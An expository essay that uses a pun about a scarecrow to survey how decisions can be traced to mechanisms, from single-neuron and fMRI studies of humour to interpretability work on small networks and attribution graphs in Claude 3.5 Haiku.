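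How familiar a picture feels doesn't fully determine whether a person says they have seen it before, because a cautious person may say no when a bolder person with the same memory would say yes. The cautious person has a higher threshold for saying yes. Layher, Skelin and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-selective neurons in the human medial frontal cortex track decision thresholds*, found single neurons that track this threshold. Telling a joke may require a similar threshold, since a speaker has to decide whether a line is good enough to say. A trace that included only the memories and associations would miss this step.

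### People speak, joke and laugh

Free conversation is closer to the scarecrow joke, because the speakers choose their own words. Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, recorded single neurons in the frontal and temporal cortex of people with epilepsy as they spoke. They used artificial language models to identify which features of language the neurons' activity reflected. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* (2026) gives the number of neurons as 579. According to NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026), the activity reflected grammar, meaning and context, in individual neurons and in groups. These findings could help with the first two demands on a trace, naming the parts and saying what they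 encode, but they don't explain why a speaker chose one remark over another.

Researchers are also beginning to decode individual words from brain activity. Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding words during sentence production*, trained classifiers on brain activity recorded while patients named six pictures, then used them to detect the same six words as the patients described scenes. Tracing how a speaker chooses a pun would mean distinguishing among tens of thousands of words, including those that came to mind but weren't chosen.

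The last step before speech is better understood. *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* reports recordings from two people in a trial of a speech device as they attempted to say sequences of sounds. Before they began, activity in an area that prepares movements already represented the sounds of a whole word. When there was more than one word, the activity mostly represented the first. If that holds for jokes, this area would be preparing "because" when the teller begins the punchline, and "outstanding", which the teller may well have already chosen, would have to be represented somewhere else.

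The most relevant study of composing humour is Amir and Biederman's *The Neural Correlates of Humor Creativity* (2016). They scanned 13 professional comedians, nine promising amateurs and 18 other people. Participants looked at *New Yorker* cartoons without their captions and had 15 seconds to think of a funny caption, a mundane one or none, as instructed. Participants rated each caption as soon as they had thought of it. Afterwards they wrote down the captions they could remember, and 81 students rated those.

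Inventing funny captions produced more activity than inventing mundane ones in several regions, including parts of the temporal lobes towards the back, the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, and the striatum, which is involved in reward. Professional comedians had more of this extra activity in the right temporal region and less in the prefrontal cortex. Among the professionals, stronger activity in the temporal regions and the striatum early in a trial preceded funnier captions, but prefrontal activity showed no such link. Amir and Biederman suggest that distant associations come together in the temporal regions while the prefrontal cortex directs a deliberate search, which experienced comedians need less.

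The findings fit this story but don't establish it. Funny captions took 2.37 seconds longer, so some of the extra activity could reflect difficulty, although greater effort wouldn't easily explain why prefrontal activity didn't predict how funny the captions were. Amir and Biederman accept that the temporal activity could come from thinking about what the characters believe and want. The striatum might help find funny associations or only register that a good one is coming. The students didn't rate the professionals' captions as funnier than anyone else's, perhaps because the researchers had chosen drawings with nothing odd for a comedian to exploit.

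Even if the interpretation is right, a scan is far too coarse to trace the joke. The scanner divided the brain into 3-millimetre cubes, each of which, at typical densities in human cortex, contains several hundred thousand neurons, roughly a thousand times as many as a leech's ganglion. If some of them represented the scarecrow and others the field, the scan would show only their combined effect on blood flow. The scanner took one image every two seconds, and blood flow takes several seconds to respond. Saying "outstanding in his field" takes less than two seconds, so recalling the scarecrow, finding the phrase and choosing it could all happen within one image. Amir and Biederman also averaged over many captions, so their results could not show how a comedian arrived at a particular one, or whether it was a new idea or an old joke adapted to the drawing.

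Electrodes inside the brain can follow faster changes. In *Intracranial study in humans*, Axelrod, Rozier and colleagues used them while patients watched a Charlie Chaplin film. But watching a joke differs from making one, and the researchers warned that they had studied only slapstick, without the irony or references that other jokes depend on (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2023).

*Laughter as a Subject and a Tool for Interdisciplinary Investigations* describes patients with Parkinson's disease who laughed when doctors stimulated the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. This is causal evidence about laughing, but a person can laugh without any joke. Caruana and Scott (2026) point out in *The neural basis of laughter* that spontaneous laughter is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so it remains difficult to study. Asking comedians where a line came from doesn't solve the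 problem either, because people are often wrong about their own reasons.

### A computer chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether recording everything in a brain would be enough to understand it. They applied neuroscience's methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early Atari game consoles. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out every connection among its 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to simulate it running games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and wire, and remove any part. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours.

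Engineers already understand this chip. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers and saving the result. A good method should lead towards an account like that.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types | There is only one physical type |
| Remove transistors one at a time | Some seemed necessary for only one game | No transistor is specialised for a game |
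| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors followed it closely | The five examples were not directly related to brightness |
| Infer influence between regions from timing | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers | The accumulator does affect them |
| Summarise all activity as six signals | Some matched the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | These signals are real, but say little about how the chip computes |

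The removal experiment is the most relevant to tracing a decision to its mechanism, because it is an intervention. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, that transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add numbers, that happens to be essential for that game, so it would be a mistake to call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Similarly, if damaging a neuron prevented the scarecrow joke, the neuron might be for puns, or it might help with every phrase of more than one word.

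Jonas and Kording themselves say we should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains, and there are good reasons to be. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, and brains do much more in parallel and evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. Examining what single cells respond to may also work better in brains, if their areas are more specialised. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it has only a few thousand parts, all of one kind, and behaves the same way every time.

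A more serious objection is that the experiments were poorly suited to the chip. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, with nobody playing, and every game uses many functions at once. They acknowledge that they might have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated one operation, such as a single sum. Neuroscientists often design tasks to isolate a function. For example, Minxha and colleagues changed the question while using the same kinds of pictures, which let them separate familiarity from the answer. Briggman and colleagues used recording and stimulation to learn something real about a leech's choice, even though they could see less than half of a ganglion.

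The methods in the table also look for patterns without starting from a hypothesis about how the chip works. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors held one of the numbers in a sum could test this with a transplant, as in the three-digit example. Jonas and Kording agree that the right hypothesis would be fairly easy to test. Thinking of it is hard because there are so many possibilities.

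For a joke told by a person, the more immediate problem is still access to the brain. Recordings from a few dozen of its roughly 86 billion neurons can't show most of the memories and alternatives involved, and doctors can't switch off parts of a patient's brain just to see how the joke changes. But full access wouldn't be enough by itself. Jonas and Kording had all the data on the chip and still didn't recover its organisation with standard methods. Engineers understand the chip because they already have concepts such as a register and an adder, and know which transistors make them up. Trained neural networks offer the same complete access, but no engineer designed their internal parts.

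## Small networks that can be taken apart completely

Training sometimes gives a network recognisable parts that nobody designed. The best-known example comes from networks that add the way a clock does, starting again from zero at a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sums like this with 113 in place of 12. They worked out how this single-layer network reached its answers.

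As *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) explains, the network represents each number as an angle, adds the angles and reads off the result. With twelve hours, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 6 becomes 180. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. The network works with the cosines and sines of the angles, which it can combine using a rule from school trigonometry:

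cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

For 8 and 6 this gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5. The matching rule for sines gives 0.87, and the angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees. Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by removing particular frequencies from the network's activity. The network needed the few frequencies in their formula but still worked without the rest.

They also followed the method as it developed. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), they divided training into three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up. Partway through training, the network therefore contains both stored answers and a general method.

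*The Clock and the Pizza* found that similar networks often learn a different method, which it calls the Pizza, that averages the two numbers' positions on the clock face. The point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the point halfway between 0 and 2 lies in the direction of 1, directly opposite 7. For any two numbers that add up to 2 on the clock, the halfway point is somewhere on the line through 1 and 7, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for 10 and 4 because their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every such line. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and copies that arrange the numbers differently can compensate for one another's failures.

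Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention can switch it abruptly from one method to the other. A correct trace of the scarecrow joke in one model might therefore be wrong for a slightly wider model that tells the same joke. Each network still has its own method, which close examination can identify, whereas in the non-uniqueness theorems several accounts fit one network.

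### Picking the right name

GPT-2 small is a real language model, with about 124 million weights. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which carry out the attention step side by side, each with its own queries and keys. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They identified 26 heads with seven roles:

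| Role | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect at the second "John" that this name has come up before |
| Previous-token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Induction heads | Use that record to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the result to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from the subject, John |
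| Name-mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it, which makes "Mary" more likely |
| Negative name-mover heads | Make the copied name less likely |
| Backup name-mover heads | Mostly take over the copying if someone switches off the name movers |

In outline, this is the algorithm that Sutter and colleagues fitted to Pythia. It outputs the name that isn't repeated. Wang and colleagues checked the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The results supported their explanation but showed gaps in it. The backup heads are a real example of why switching off one part at a time can mislead.

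The circuit also describes how the model usually succeeds, which may not explain a particular answer. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got only 79.7% of such sentences right. A head is also a large unit, so we can know that one copies names without knowing how its weights recognise a name.

The circuit is now so well known that it is a poor test of whether AI can do this kind of research, because a model that seems to discover it may be reciting it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description by GPT-5 that lists the standard heads but credits the work to Anthropic, although Redwood Research did it.

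### A plan that researchers can read and change

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) took apart a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planning procedure.

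Taufeeque and colleagues studied a part of the network's memory that consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The network updates them three times before each move. The researchers inspected every channel and found that many hold the plan in a form that people can read. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it right. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, two squares have high numbers in a "box down" channel and two in a "box right" channel. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

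The weights show how the network makes the plan:

1. It marks possible first moves next to each box, and possible last moves next to each target.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so it turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route emerge.
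4. Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

In one puzzle, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the network's memory with similar strength, but the weights slightly favoured down, and within a couple of moves that route had suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This is very close to the explanation we would like for the joke. We know which option the network chose, which it rejected, and why, which was a small bias in the weights rather than anything about the puzzle.

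Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the plan's role by erasing what selected channels carried over from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

Then they edited the plan, using a set of 10,000 moves, to see whether the player would make a different move. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, but editing the channels for the player's own path worked only 53.2% of the time, because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Earlier researchers had read the plan with probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise something in a network's activations. Edits based on those probes worked 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the player.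 The probes had also picked up channels that correlated with the plan, so they predicted moves well without isolating what caused them.

Taufeeque and colleagues used the account to extend what the network could do. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle after they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

Training penalized the player slightly for every step, and the network tends to take short routes. But the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the player take the longer of two paths. A researcher looking for a part that stores "prefer short routes" would not find it in the plan. A model's desire to amuse could likewise be a side effect of how it puts phrases together.

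Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and they could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They found the same kinds of channels and path-extending weights in four other networks trained from different random starts, so the method seems fairly stable here, unlike in the addition networks. But the search is easier in Sokoban than in a language model planning a rhyme or a punchline, because each place in the Sokoban network's memory corresponds to a place on the board, which shows researchers where to look.

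### Language models with most of their weights removed

Researchers can also try to make language models easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

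Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

In one task, the model had to close quoted text in Python with the same mark that opened it, either single or double. The circuit has only nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quoted text is due to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to choose the closing one. Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model does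 the task, but the components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may be used for other tasks too.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The model should therefore make mistakes on long lists, where the average is diluted. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model closes both, but two in twenty tokens average 0.1, so it closes only one. Gao and colleagues tried long lists and the model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They also fooled the model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. These results are impressive on the fourth demand on a trace, predicting what happens when something changes, because studying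 the circuit let the researchers predict a mistake that would have been hard to guess from the model's normal behaviour.

Gao and colleagues chose their three worked examples because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even so, the full bracket circuit has dozens of minor parts that the account above leaves out.

Making the models readable also means they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They expect readable models will probably never match the most capable ones.

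Gao and colleagues aim for full understanding because, they argue, the more popular methods get readable circuits by hiding complicated, half-understood computations inside their building blocks. A circuit found this way may partly reflect the blocks the researchers chose. Gao's team would like to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. If the same small mechanisms recur in sparse and ordinary models of all sizes, researchers would know what to look for in the most advanced ones. A less demanding option is to train a sparse counterpart to an advanced model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

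Both plans require sparse models to resemble ordinary ones inside, and the evidence for that is still limited. Some of it comes from the mistake that both kinds of model make with long lists. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

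*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It examines one of the OpenAI models, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary Pythia model. A substantial share of the remaining weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, unlike in the ordinary models. Explaining a weight is a step towards answering Yudkowsky and Soares's harder question of why a model has the thoughts it has.

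### Tiny networks that resist explanation

A network that performs a simple task can still be hard to explain. In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers wrote in their Transformer Circuits Thread that they knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks with a hidden layer recognise handwritten digits. They had expected these networks to be easier to explain than language models, but found the problem harder than expected and moved on.

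The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. The Center asks for an unusual kind of explanation, an estimate of how often a network is right, worked out from its weights without running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by testing the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

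The networks it has studied longest read a list of numbers and say where the second largest is.

| Weights | Neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | Best version built by hand | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, using 22 neurons | No |

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. In the hand-built version, one neuron computes the second number minus the first, the other computes the first minus the second, and each replaces a negative result with zero. For the list (3, 5), the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the output weights turn these values into a higher score for the first position. For (5, 3), they hold 0 and 2, and the second position gets the higher score. The trained network does nearly the same, but some of its weights don't quite balance.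 From the size of the imbalance, the Center calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Measuring the rate by trial takes tens of thousands of examples.

The Center also has a test for when to stop explaining, which it calls surprise accounting. Each fact that the explanation checks without giving a reason for it adds to the surprise, which is measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. For the smallest network, the signs and sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, four comparisons add another 4, and two near-perfect balances add about 22. The total of 40 is plausibly about as much as training had to get right to find such a good network, so the explanation doesn't seem to be missing anything important. But it still went through the possible cases one by one. In deeper networks the number of cases grows exponentially, so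 the list would be longer than the network itself.

In the network with 432 weights, the Center could explain five of the 16 neurons. One holds roughly the largest number up to the previous step, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with the largest so far, but two of them leave out one of the earlier numbers. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, so these two neurons give a useful clue about which number was largest. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the Center could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well.

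Readers tried to go further in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula that accounted for 99.2% of the variation in four neurons. Another found that switching off almost any neuron seriously impaired the network, and that the network seems to represent positions in the list by an angle that turns as it reads, rather like the clock in the addition networks. Someone asked in reply whether this could yield an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. The second reader reported getting close, but by mid-November 2026 the Alignment Research Center had not announced on its blog a solution by a person or an AI.

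The Center has made more progress on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers, as it describes in *Competing with sampling*. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a way to estimate the average output of wide random networks more accurately than sampling. In 2026 it also launched a contest on random networks with the platform AIcrowd. The contest announcement calls doing the same for trained networks "remarkably hard".

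A trace of one decision only has to meet part of the Center's standard. On a single list, the 432-weight network produces only 160 activations, 16 at each of ten steps. Once we know which neurons are active at each step, the rest is multiplication and addition, so we can calculate exactly how much each number in the list contributed to the answer. We can't yet explain why contributions of those sizes pick out the right position on nearly every list. For the joke, the equivalent would be knowing exactly how much "award" and "scarecrow" each raised "outstanding" without knowing what the neurons in between represent.

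AI systems may soon do much of this work. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network. Without tools, Astra identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It also wrote small game-playing networks from scratch that beat networks trained for 100 million steps. In a language model with 0.8 billion weights, it found a fault in the weights that made the model's reasoning loop. Changing 0.016% of the weights raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

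Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a skilled person could do all of this. The game network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and corresponded to squares on the screen, so three lines of code can draw a map from which most people could recognise some of the games. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that some of the eight experiments cover thousands of trials while others rest on three or four correct answers. The repair and the networks written from scratch are better evidence of understanding than the guessing game, because Astra had to work out what particular weights do or should do. Someone can recognise Breakout from the row of squares where the paddle moves without knowing how the network decides where to move it.

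## Tracing one output of a language model step by step

Capable language models have far too many weights to analyze one by one, but researchers can still ask how a model produced one word on one occasion. The most developed method for answering this question is the attribution graph, which Anthropic published in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

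### Building the graph

Because most of a model's neurons have no single meaning, Ameisen and colleagues replace them with a transcoder. The transcoder is a second network that takes the same input as the neurons and learns to produce the same output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder also yields a few active features, but it only redescribes the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder replaces the computation between two points, so researchers can work out how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda had already built circuits this way in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

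In Anthropic's version, each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graphs. With ordinary transcoders, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the new version merged. The dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. On a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time in a test that excluded the easiest tokens. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They record how the original model distributed its attention and hold that distribution fixed, along with some scaling factors. They also measure the difference between the transcoder's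 and the neurons' outputs at each layer and token, and add it back in. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but not necessarily by the same mechanism.

With attention frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum. Every earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by its effective weight on the target. Here is an invented example from the scarecrow joke, in which the target is a feature that promotes the word "outstanding":

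| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellence | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Serious question | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Error | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The effective weight depends partly on attention. Suppose the excellence feature is active at "award", and its weight on the target would be 0.75 if attention took all its information from that token. If attention takes only 80% from there, the effective weight is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the share were 40%, the weight would be 0.3 and the total only 0.4. The graph would show the smaller contribution, but not why attention took less information from "award".

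A feature becomes active only if its total input passes a threshold. The two named sources supply only 0.6 between them, so if the threshold here is 0.8, the feature would have stayed off without the 0.4 from the error. That part of the cause is unidentified, and nobody can trace it further back, because no links lead into an error.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so researchers next remove the features and links that have the least influence on the final word. One way to measure influence is to ignore the signs of the contributions and turn their sizes into shares. In the example, the sizes add up to 2.2, so excellence supplies 55% of the influence on the target, the serious question 27% and the error 18%. Shares multiply along a path, so if "award" supplies 70% of the influence on the excellence feature, it supplies 0.7 × 0.55, or about 38%, of the influence on the target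 by that route. Adding up all the routes gives each feature's total influence on the final word. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

The pruned graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links, so researchers group similar features by hand. For example, the 18-layer model correctly completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features at "Digital" responded to that word in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one. In the simplified graph, each of the last three words led to features for its initial, and those led to features for saying "DAG".

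This graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers turn a group of features up or down in that model, often to the negative of its normal value, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying a word that starts with "DA". Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running these tests, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

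The process is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the human work takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Recalling a fact

The scarecrow joke starts from a remembered fact, that scarecrows stand in fields. The best-known trace of a language model recalling a fact uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have memorised this answer, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

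The graph showed signs of both. Features for Dallas raised features for Texas, and features for "capital" raised features for saying the name of a capital. Together these raised features for saying "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin ran alongside. Lindsey and colleagues then changed one group at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
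| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last change, they swapped in the California features from a run in which the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. This works like the transplants that Geiger and colleagues used for sums, except that the transplanted parts have names. The model's answer switched to Sacramento, which would not have happened if it could only recite "Austin" after "Dallas". The swap does not show how much the two-step route normally contributed compared with the shortcut, because a strong enough intervention on one route can overwhelm the other. Some swaps did need a stronger intervention, particularly when the new place was not a US state.

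The two-step route may be common. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that circuits for this kind of recall look similar in Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model from Google.

Other facts depend on two parallel routes. The 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One route started from "plays" and "sport" and favoured sports in general, while the other started from the name and favoured basketball over football. Suppressing the start of either route strongly affected the answer and affected the other route less. The model may complete the joke in a similar way, with "award" favouring words of praise in general and "scarecrow" favouring the one that also fits a field.

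One of the features that Ameisen and colleagues put in the Michael Jordan group responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. That doesn't invalidate the trace of this answer, because the feature did carry information about him here. But its label describes its role on this prompt, so someone who saw the feature in another trace could easily misinterpret it.

Researchers can see more clearly what features encode when the task is arithmetic, because they can try every case. Lindsey and colleagues report that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two main routes. One produces an estimate near 92, the other uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5, and only 95 fits both. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and ends as 9 + 9 would. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave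 91, which has no similarly simple explanation.

The feature that combines a 6 with a 9 was also active in some surprising places, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model was using the feature to predict that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is unusually good evidence that the feature encodes a piece of arithmetic rather than just part of a stored answer to 36 + 59. A feature for "stands in fields" would need to pass a similar test. Changing it should affect what the model writes about cows and farmhands as well as scarecrows.

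### Aiming at a last word

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could in principle reach the end of a line without having prepared for it. Lindsey and colleagues used rhyme to examine whether Haiku prepares line endings in advance. They gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

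Important parts of the circuit for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and these later helped to produce the final word. The researchers had expected to show that Haiku doesn't plan, and that "rabbit" emerged only at the end of the line, with one route favouring words that made sense there and another favouring words that rhymed. They also made a graph for the word "like". The same rabbit features activated features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like", so the intended ending also influenced the words that led up to it.

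When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rabbit features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "a powerful habit". When they also added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the change at any other token did not affect the ending. They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

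This is one of the most convincing traces of a single output. It identifies the candidate words, shows where they were active and predicts what the model will write if one is suppressed. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence than injecting "green" because it removes something the model was already using, while an injection shows only what the model can be made to do. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

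### When models plan

Several teams have since looked for planning in models with public weights. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2 2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features that pointed to a later word and whose suppression both removed that word and changed the words before it. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, where the circuit combined features for sounds with features for compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". So Gemma improvised, much as Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to do.

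The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which is item 1 in Python because counting starts from 0. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma after the list's name that introduces the instruction for how to sort it. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

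Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much broader conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism that is present from a billion weights upwards. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights using steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. To switch a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations at the end of many first lines with each rhyme and took the difference. They then added this difference, somewhat enlarged, as the model finished reading a new first line. Without steering, Gemma-2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so steering also changed words before the rhyme.

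Hanna and Ameisen apply a stricter standard, under which a plan has to cause both the later word and some earlier text that prepares for it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already have "Austin" active, but it would write "is" next even if it didn't know the capital. A better test is "Someone who handles financial records is", because the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it reaches "accountant". They traced Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and only the largest reliably chose "an".

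In that model's graph, features for "accountant" strengthened features for saying "an". Switching off features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed, multiplying these features by five improved its choice, even in versions with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default and don't need a plan for it.

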